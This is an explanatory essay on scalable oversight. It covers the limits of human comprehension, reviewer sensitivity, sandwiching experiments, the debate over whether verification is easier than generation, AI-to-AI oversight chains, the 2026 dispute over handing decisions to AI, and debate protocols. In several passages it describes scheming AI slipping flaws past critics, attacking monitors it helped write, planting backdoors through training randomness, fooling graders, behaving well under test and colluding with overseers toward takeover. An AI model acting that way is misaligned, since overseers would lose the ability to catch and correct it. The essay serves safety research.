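# Human comprehension as a limit on AI-assisted oversight of more capable AI

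## What a human approval is supposed to show

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task in question. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as how to make good use of limited human attention. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on ability, considering systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Many proposed methods rely on AI assistance, meaning AI tools that argue, criticise, explain, summarise or check on behalf of a human overseer. The judge is whoever makes the final decision to accept or reject the work, which in some experiments is a weaker AI model.

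Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge answers that OpenAI's GPT-4 had given to 48 specialist questions. One question offered two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, a constructed language. The translations differed in one word, *klaku* in version A and *krixa* in version B. GPT-4 picked A, on the grounds that *krixa* means "scream". The freelancers knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They could search the internet for about twenty minutes, without consulting any other AI, before putting a probability on each version. Of the 116 people in the study (ten more worked without GPT-4's answers), only three said they had ever learned a constructed language, so hardly any of them could have written the translation they had to judge.

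### Three grounds for approving work

A freelancer who backs version A might do so out of comprehension of the sentence, verification of the answer, or trust in GPT-4.

Comprehension is the ability to explain, without AI help, what a piece of work does and why it is right or wrong. For example, a Lojban speaker comparing two versions of a text can say what each word contributes and why one version is better. AI help is excluded because a person can repeat an AI-written explanation without understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, want AI companies to test for comprehension with an audit similar to a thesis defence. Researchers would answer an auditor's questions about what their contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They could use AI tools to find and display material, but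 not to analyse it or generate answers.

Verification means establishing that work is correct, with or without understanding why. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses a standard example from logic to show how a weak judge can check a strong system. Suppose an AI system reports that some choice of true and false for x, y and z satisfies the formula (x or y) and (not-x or z) and (not-y or not-z). If the system also supplies the choice (x and z true, y false), anyone can substitute the values and see that each bracket holds. With thousands of variables, finding a solution may be infeasible for a person, but checking one by substitution is still routine, and the judge can be certain of the answer without knowing how the system found it.

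That kind of checking needs a specification, a precise statement of what the work must achieve, separate from how it achieves it. The formula is its own specification, but nobody can write one for a good translation, so the freelancer has only partial checks. An online dictionary gives the meanings of *klaku* and *krixa* but doesn't show whether the grammar around them is sound. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from knowing facts about the universe that people have not learned. A judge cannot confirm such facts by substitution.

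A judge who can neither explain the work nor check it can only trust whoever made or checked it. GPT-4's answers in the study were right 75% of the time, so a freelancer who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. The freelancers averaged 73% or 74% after their research, depending on the group. Blanket trust is therefore a reasonable way to get answers, but it provides no oversight because it approves right and wrong translations alike.

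The person approving the work is often trusting a second AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", saying that staff had no real choice but to have another instance of the company's Astra model read the first one's output. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies a weakness in such arrangements. If AI systems help write the monitors and logging tools that later oversee AI, the oversight is no longer an independent safeguard, and a scheming system could attack it. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming is an AI's covert pursuit of its own aims.)

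Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI output without comprehension is meaningless. This is too strong as a general claim, since the judge in the logic example who has done the substitution knows something definite about the work. The claim is much more plausible for approvals that rest on trust alone, and for approvals of research code that has no complete specification to check against.

### When an approval carries information

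A rubber stamp is an approval that is almost as likely for bad work as for good work. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are flawed. A lax reviewer passes 98% of the sound outputs and 90% of the flawed ones. That reviewer approves 931 sound outputs and 45 flawed ones, so 4.6% of the approved work is flawed, compared with 5% before review. A careful reviewer also passes 98% of the sound outputs but only 20% of the flawed ones. That reviewer approves 941 outputs, of which 10, or about 1.1%, are flawed.

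In general, if a share *p* of the work is flawed, and a reviewer passes sound work at rate *s* and flawed work at rate *f*, the flawed share of the approved work is

*pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

When a reviewer passes flawed and sound work at the same rate (*f* = *s*), the flawed share of approved work is *p*, the same as before the review. The review lowers that share only to the extent that *s* exceeds *f*, and the ratio of *s* to *f* is about 1.1 for the lax reviewer and 4.9 for the careful one. Rejecting more work does not help by itself. A reviewer who passes 22% of sound work and 20% of flawed work rejects more than three quarters of everything, yet 4.6% of the approved work is still flawed.

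The lax reviewer approves 97.6% of all outputs and the careful one 94.1%, so an outsider who sees only the approvals would struggle to tell them apart. To measure the difference, someone has to plant errors and count how many each reviewer approves. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates sensitivity, or how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, or how readily the observer gives one answer rather than the other. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

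*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests five AI models as overseers. The models saw restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the customer's requirements, and they were always given the review that exposed the violation. Together they rejected more than 99% of the flawed recommendations. But the most susceptible model also rejected 58% of the correct ones, and this rose to 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully the assistant had checked them. At that rate, few errors got past the model, but its rejections gave almost no information about whether a recommendation was flawed. The study is a poor guide to how well overseers catch hidden faults, because the models always had the decisive evidence in front of them.

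*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that to catch flawed work, an overseer needs the relevant cues to be available, and must notice them and interpret them correctly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a human in the loop helps only if that person can see what is happening without relying on the system. The freelancers had independent access to the internet, yet they were more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any one claim raised confidence in the whole answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the freelancers' judgements were still weak evidence of whether an answer was correct.

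Such measurements matter because developers rely on human review when they argue that a system is safe. In its safety case on scheming, Google DeepMind assumed that oversight of AI systems inside the company would be at least as effective as oversight of human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes the counter-argument that this baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated".

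### The oversight threshold

The oversight threshold is the capability level above which overseers, even with all the help they have, no longer reliably catch a system's bad work. In the notation above, it is the level at which *f* has come too close to *s*. How close is too close depends on how much harm a missed error would do. The threshold also varies with the task, the judge and the assistance, so better tools may raise it, though people disagree about whether they can keep doing so indefinitely. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that treats the probability of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap, which is how much more able the overseen system is than its judge on a stated measure. On that approach, the threshold is a point on a curve, set by the success rate one requires.

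Below the threshold, reviewers can catch failures such as a faked test result, and developers can then look for the cause and change the training. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this approach for early AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Developers would give top priority to safeguards that let them notice a misaligned model and correct course, even if they have no general solution to alignment. Above the threshold, reviewers approve the bad work, and nobody learns from it until it does damage, some of which may be irreversible.

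Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) examines the worst version of this worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because failure would kill everyone who could have learned from it. Carlsmith ties the phrase to the first moment when AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. From then on, safety depends on the systems choosing not to try, and developers may not know that this moment has come.

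Carlsmith sees some reasons for hope. Developers can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, such as by catching an AI attempting a takeover. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working in safer settings that resemble the dangerous one closely enough. The main question is whether developers can learn enough in safer settings about the motives of AI systems, since those systems might be trying to stop them from finding out.

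The oversight threshold and the first critical try may come at different times. A system could get flawed code past every reviewer while still being far from able to seize power. The damage might be expensive, but people would survive to study it. The order matters because if systems cross the threshold well before the critical try, developers approach that try without having caught the failures they were supposed to learn from.

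Carlsmith writes that people might need another superintelligent AI to supervise a superintelligent assistant whose behaviour they cannot understand. Even if no single system then has a decisive advantage, the overseer and the AI it oversees may have one together if they can coordinate.

If nobody can verify the work, a human approval can rest only on trust in the system that did it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets out a plan for the stage when AI systems are too capable to control and people hand over virtually all safety research and strategic decisions to them. For this to go well, the systems must not be scheming, and they must be aligned enough and good enough at the work. Redwood Research recommends deferring to systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. People are also more likely to be able to assess the evidence for trusting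 a less capable system.

### Sandwiching

People can't tell whether oversight of a task worked if none of them can do the task. Sandwiching is an experimental design that avoids this problem by using a task on which an AI system is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the method under study to try to get reliable work out of the system, without help from the experts, who only assess the result at the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022.

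They used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of live experts. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had to answer within five minutes. The participants could question a chat model with 52 billion parameters however they liked. Average accuracy was as follows.

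| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher on both tests than the model's best result alone. This was encouraging in 2022, but the result is now dated and comes from only four people per test, after the team excluded one unusually high scorer from each group of five. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers do not. They were overconfident as well. On the MMLU questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the group was right 81% of the time.

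Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found a less flattering explanation for the MMLU result. Participants were less likely to answer correctly when they went beyond a single exchange with the model, which fits a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. This pattern is only suggestive, because hard questions would also produce long conversations. A person and a model working this way can outscore either one alone without the person catching any error in the model's reasoning, and their advantage shrinks as models come to know whatever people know. In a similar experiment with 192 participants, using questions that few of them were expected to know much about, Recchia and colleagues found that assisted people scored 71%, below the model's own 75%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) treats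 it as widely accepted that AI often outperforms naïve human oversight, and looks for gains in the different kinds of error that people and AI make.

More recent sandwiching work uses open-ended tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert guides a model that writes the requirements for a piece of software, and success is judged by how close the result comes to what expert supervision achieves. The comparison covers only the requirements because reviewing a large codebase would itself take substantial expertise. In October 2026, however, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

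The design also depends on experts who are better than the system, and they are becoming scarce. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that span so many specialities that no single expert can give the right answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know a patient's diagnosis but can often rule out cardiac causes. The paper's method uses such exclusions, in place of correct answers, to estimate how well a system performs and to train it.

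## The case for and against a ceiling on assisted human judgement

When no expert can do a task, any human who approves the work could not have produced it. Optimists think such approvals can still be informative, and that AI assistance can keep raising the oversight threshold. They start from the idea that checking work is often easier than producing it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers judge their staff with far less effort than the jobs take. Computer science has a formal version of this idea. The class NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions can be checked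 quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

Leike's closest analogy to overseeing AI research is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62% of the time, and committees that agree may have missed the same flaw. Leike is right that peer review carries information, but a safety case would need a better filter.

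Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to check than honest work. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw.

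John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks the appeal to NP is nearly circular. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is weak evidence about other problems. Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

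Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that a judge need not accept whatever work is submitted. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one of 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, you can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. This is a good answer when the work has a form that is easy to check. Otherwise the judge will reject a lot of sound work, or come under pressure to approve work that nobody has checked.

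Wentworth replied that an adversary would look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that under that penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation to AI needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

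They came closest to agreement on computer security. Both accepted that writing secure software is easier than verifying that arbitrary software is secure, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But Christiano argued that once someone has found a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly. He cited the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries he had looked at, laypeople could recognise the trick soon after someone pointed it out. An AI critic could therefore search for flaws and leave the human to decide whether an alleged flaw is real.

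This is the best argument for AI assistance, but as another commenter noted, confirming and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. Wentworth added that people would rarely notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so the small number of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano replied that in software, anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system. A plan for making a future AI system safe has no equivalent test that is safe to run.

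In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth expects that close research into almost any household object, such as a keyboard or a pair of flip-flops, would reveal defects worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these defects. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they don't understand what they want well enough to notice when they haven't got it.

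The obvious reply is that buying a flawed refrigerator is still far better than trying to build one. This supports delegation as a way to get useful things, just as trusting GPT-4 was a reasonable way to get answers to specialist questions. It supports oversight less well, because the buyer still hasn't noticed the flaw. Wentworth's deeper point is that nobody can write down a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for a particular buyer's long-term values, so even a mathematical proof that it is the best would rest on assumptions the buyer can't check. Wentworth doesn't expect outsourcing to work generally, but still sees a significant chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work to AI.

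### Splitting a question into parts

If a piece of work is too hard to judge as a whole, people might judge it in parts. In one of Christiano's models, a person does a little work on a question and passes subquestions to AI assistants, which do the same until the remaining questions are small enough to answer directly. Leike favours a related method, recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistance to evaluate AI systems on harder and harder tasks. Leike expects it to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not forever.

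Splitting a task into parts works if a person can judge each part separately and if sound parts make a sound whole. Small error rates become a problem when there are many parts. Suppose an argument has 1,000 essential steps, each with a 0.1% chance of containing an error that its checker misses. If these chances are independent, the argument has a 63% chance of containing at least one missed error. Repeated checks can reduce this chance, provided the checkers don't all make the same mistakes. Another approach is debate, in which the judge looks only at the steps that two AI systems dispute. Researchers have proved results about when this is enough.

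Parts can also fit together badly. In the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* and on the later post, critics of delegation repeatedly raised requirements that apply to a whole system. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 of a company's workers do their jobs correctly. If the product fails, a worker who made one component can't tell, even afterwards, whether that component was at fault.

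In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith doubts that assistance of this kind could help average workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, evaluate new research in string theory. One likely reason is that the subquestions would also be about string theory, so answering them would take years of studying physics. Carlsmith presents the doubt as an impression and considers it an open question how far the methods can go. The example also concerns untrained people, and physicists from a neighbouring field might do much better with the same help.

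### Does oversight labour keep pace?

In a more ambitious argument, AI does most of the overseeing. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. The essay starts with AI agents capable of research projects that would take a human expert 12 months, and assumes developers can still reliably check whether the agents follow instructions on these projects. The developers ask the agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects. That system builds a more capable successor, and so on.

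The essay suggests two ways for the weaker agents to oversee the stronger one. Many 12-month agents could jointly score a single 24-month agent. They could also take hard forecasting questions from historical data and withhold the outcomes, which would let them grade answers they could not have produced. No generation has to judge a system vastly smarter than itself. As AI systems improve, their work becomes harder for people to evaluate, but the systems also contribute more labour to evaluating it.

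More labour helps when the checking can be divided into parts or when someone already knows the answers. It helps less when the overseers share a blind spot, because a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same flaw. Historical outcomes can train a forecaster, but they don't show whether a new model will behave well in situations that have never arisen. The chain also depends on how reliably each generation passes on its trustworthiness. If each handover has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60%. The essay raises the opposite hope, that a partly aligned system will build a better aligned one, but it reports no experiment on a whole chain.

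A commenter on the essay objected that the plan depends on a sharp overseer at the start, which is missing. The commenter recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because this was easier than holding it and fooled the human graders. Arguments about AI safety could fool their graders in the same way. The essay's author replied that people need to align only the first system in the chain, which need not be much smarter than they are. By this reasoning, if superintelligent systems were building vast solar collectors around the sun in 2035, slightly weaker superintelligent systems would oversee them, so humans would not need to.

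The essay accepts a ceiling on human judgement but denies that it matters. Even if the argument is right, a human approval late in the chain would provide no independent information about the work. Its value would depend on how well people had checked the first systems and on whether every later generation had stayed honest.

### Work that is too powerful to check

In *AGI Ruin*, written in 2022 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that the first developers of AGI must use it for a "pivotal" act, one powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. If people can't perform such an act today, an AI that can must know something they don't, so they can't fully predict what its plan would do from their own knowledge. He concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable".

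Judges can sometimes check an output that relies on knowledge they lack. For example, a judge who doesn't know the solution to a large logical formula can still verify a proposed one by substituting it into the formula. Yudkowsky compares the situation to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who would not understand why the air comes out cold. But they could build one and feel the air. The argument that missing knowledge prevents checking is much stronger for a plan that acts on the whole world, because nobody has specified what a good outcome is and a failed trial could be fatal.

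Whether AI must perform a pivotal act is also disputed. Leike wants a system that does better alignment research than people can, and people could discard any of its work that they can't rigorously evaluate. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* likewise relies on research projects of about a year. It quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that an AI able to solve alignment would have to exceed humanity's geniuses, and that people couldn't trust such an AI before they had solved alignment. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard alignment is. People may be able to check most of the work if a large amount of ordinary research is enough, but they may have to trust the AI if alignment takes an insight beyond any human.

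People can evaluate the system as well as its output. Carlsmith describes predicting how an AI will behave on tasks people can't grade by studying its behaviour on tasks they can grade and examining its internal workings. This weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion if the AI is honest. But a scheming AI could deliberately behave well in the tests, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive its developers.

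Carlsmith's own position is more hopeful than the string theory example suggests. It separates research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of work | How people judge it |
|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" work | Did a clear measurement improve? |
| Normal science, including mathematics | Do the data fit, do the predictions hold, is the proof correct? |
| Conceptual research, such as philosophy | Mostly by thinking about it |

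Much alignment research belongs in the second row, where people have a good record of telling good work from bad, but their record on conceptual questions is much weaker. On this view, the ceiling depends on the kind of question, and human judgement fails earliest where neither experiments nor formal checks are available.

### Oversight as a matter of degree

Some researchers think it is misleading to focus on work that nobody could ever understand. People could often judge a particular AI action if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes far too many actions for them to do this every time. On this view, scalable oversight has the more modest purpose of lowering the error rate with given resources.

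Suppose AI agents submit 10,000 code changes a month, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes nearly 1,700 hours. If the reviewers catch half the flawed changes, 50 get through. An AI critic that raises the catch rate to 80% in the same time, without more false alarms, reduces that number to 20. Developers might instead use the critic to halve the review time, or to examine a few suspicious changes in depth. Speed can matter as much as cost, because agents may have to wait for a reviewer before doing anything risky.

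This is the most useful view for early systems that are not much more capable than people. A company would probably catch a dangerous action by such a system if it spent its whole budget examining that one action, but a ten-minute review could easily miss it. Developers can measure how often reviews catch errors by planting some, and they can improve that rate with better tools without first settling whether there is an ultimate ceiling.

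Average miss rates are misleading when the system chooses which errors to make. A critic that catches 80% of accidental flaws may catch none of the flaws a scheming system designed to get past it. A low average miss rate also gives little assurance if one missed action could be catastrophic. Tests therefore need to include planted errors designed to fool the reviewers, and developers need to decide in advance how many misses they will accept.

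### What to do if there is a ceiling

One response is to slow development before systems cross the threshold. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). By September, executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

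A slowdown gives people time to build better checking tools but does little to improve unaided human ability. Yudkowsky argues that restraint by the leading developers only postpones the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. Carlsmith thinks restraint is extremely important but worries that a long global pause would be hard to achieve.

Developers could also restrict AI to work that people can check. Carlsmith recommends starting with alignment research that experiments or formal methods can test, then using the results to improve the evaluation of everything else. Yudkowsky objects that a safe, weak system does not stop a competitor from building a dangerous one. If that is right, the restriction works only when competitors accept it too, so it depends on the same cooperation as a slowdown.

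The remaining option is to hand decisions over to AI. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of automated alignment research. The hand-off need not happen as soon as AI does the research better than humans, because humans might still supervise and intervene when they see a problem. Redwood Research's plan for deferring to AI would extend the hand-off to strategic decisions.

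### The dispute of November 2026

Handing decisions over to AI became a public controversy in late 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October and published it the next month as *The Silent Consensus*, presenting it as his personal view. He said the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thought people shared this expectation because it seemed inevitable, not because they agreed it was good.

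In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this account to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

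Supporters of handing decisions to AI argue, as Mills describes it, that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing harm, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They cite self-driving cars. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

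Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) said that Axios stood by its report, and found the executives closer in practice than their rhetoric suggested. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

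Amodei's examples differ in how people could check the AI. Accident records can show that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers, and clinical trials can test a drug, even if nobody understands how the AI made its choices. Software is harder to check, because a program can pass its tests and still contain a hidden flaw. People don't agree on what a good result would be in governance. Amodei also wrote that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security, which would rule out AI government even if AI governed better.

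Control can also pass to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition will push companies and states to replace people with AI one function at a time, until voting and consumer choice no longer have much influence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. They could then keep the legal right to decide but approve AI's proposals without being able to judge them.

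Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is hardest to apply to building new AI systems. Writing the code for a successor is a task, but it also shapes how that successor will behave when people rely on it. Amodei accepts that this automation may need limits, since it could advance AI faster than people can control it or adapt to it.

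## Debate between AIs as a way for a weaker judge to decide

Splitting a large piece of work into parts doesn't help much if a person then has to check every part. Debate is a way of choosing which part to check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be unable to answer the question alone, decides which system wins. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using these verdicts to train AI on questions whose answers people can't check directly.

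### How a debate runs

The two systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most useful true information. Each verdict rewards one system and penalizes the other, so over many debates both learn which statements win. The two systems can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched.

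Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change after every statement, so the debate should continue until one system has nothing left to say that would change it again. The debate follows a single line of argument rather than listing all the merits of both places, and a system that abandons its line loses.

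The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest debaters win and training favours honesty. Developers could then use the trained system's answers without holding a debate each time. Human verdicts would have shaped the system, but nobody would have judged those particular answers.

### A million steps and one check

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can narrow a dispute. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576 (2^20). Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. A judge working alone would have to test about a million numbers to check her claim.

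Alice must say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. She answers 43,390 in the lower half and 38,636 in the upper, and the judge confirms that these add up to her total. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Bob has counted the primes and picks the upper half, where her count is wrong. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After 20 halvings, one number remains, say 1,022,117. Alice says it is prime, and Bob says it is 1,009 times 1,013. The judge multiplies the two numbers and rules for Bob. Bob could not have won if Alice had told the truth throughout.

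The method also works for a long chain of steps, such as a simulation. Alice states the result at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about only one step.

Debate lets a judge verify a whole answer by understanding one small part of it. In the primes example, the judge must understand what a prime is and why a wrong total means that the count for at least one half is also wrong. Without the second point, the judge wouldn't know that the last number settles the dispute. But the judge doesn't need to know how to count the primes efficiently, and still couldn't explain why the answer is 82,025.

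### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a quick algorithm, *H*. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If *H* answers alone, it can settle the problems in a class called P. If one AI proposes answers for *H* to check, the range widens to NP, the class behind Leike's argument that checking is easier than producing. Debate adds an opponent. For a question *q*, Alice can win if

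∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … *H*(*q*, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ by Bob, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until *H* accepts.

Debate with a polynomial number of turns can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A novice who can't tell whether an expert's opening move is good can still watch two very strong players finish the game and count the score.

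Debate provides the strongest theoretical case against a ceiling on oversight. Irving and colleagues infer that, above some level of judging ability, only the AI systems' own capacity limits debate. They leave open whether people reach that level, and they describe the results from complexity theory as analogies.

The judge may also need to read very little. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation and Bob names one that is wrong. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that the judge must then inspect at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate for a computation of *s* simple logical steps. With a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step Bob disputes, and three more for that step's result and two inputs.

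Harder problems need a longer debate, but the debaters can then apply cross-examination to the verdict itself. Alice writes out how the judge would evaluate the debate, and Bob disputes one step of that evaluation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, and that the number of bits the judge must read grows only as the logarithm of the input's size. They give a figure of around 20 for an input of a million bits, though the exact number depends on the problem. If evaluating the debate takes *n*³ steps for an input of *n* bits, their formula gives 63 for the same input, which is still very few.

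Most of those bits are an address, so the judge has to understand only one logical operation. But this works only if someone can write out the judge's reasoning as a series of such operations, and nobody can do that for a person's opinion on whether an experiment is convincing. The open problems listed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues include questions of human values and judges whose workings are opaque.

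### What has to go right

All of these results assume optimal play. In the primes example, Bob had to know which half was wrong. If Alice is much more capable, Bob may be unable to refute Alice's lies. In 2018, Irving and colleagues got close to optimal play only on a toy problem, in which an image classifier judged handwritten digits from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance.

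The judge must also be right about the last step of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are each unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that it must be, because this step requires understanding only its logical form. But people also reason with many concepts that nobody has formalised, and judging disputes about those requires some grasp of the concepts themselves.

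Finally, the debaters must be able to narrow the dispute to something the judge finds easy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an assessment of whether a new AI agent is scheming. One of the smaller questions is how much an experiment on a different model, deliberately trained to misbehave, reveals about this agent. Experts may disagree even about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Several experiments may also share a flaw, so judging each one separately doesn't show how strong they are together. To decide such questions, the judge needs an expert's understanding of the evidence and how its parts are related.

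### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Suppose Alice gives an argument of 1,000 steps for a false conclusion. Every step looks plausible, exactly one is wrong, and neither system can find it. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but can only guess which half of the argument contains the flaw. Narrowing 1,000 steps to one takes about ten such guesses, and the chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. If any guess is wrong, the judge ends up examining a sound step and rules for Alice.

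One debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that an equally capable opponent can't refute with reasonable effort. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces to work by Beth Barnes in 2020.

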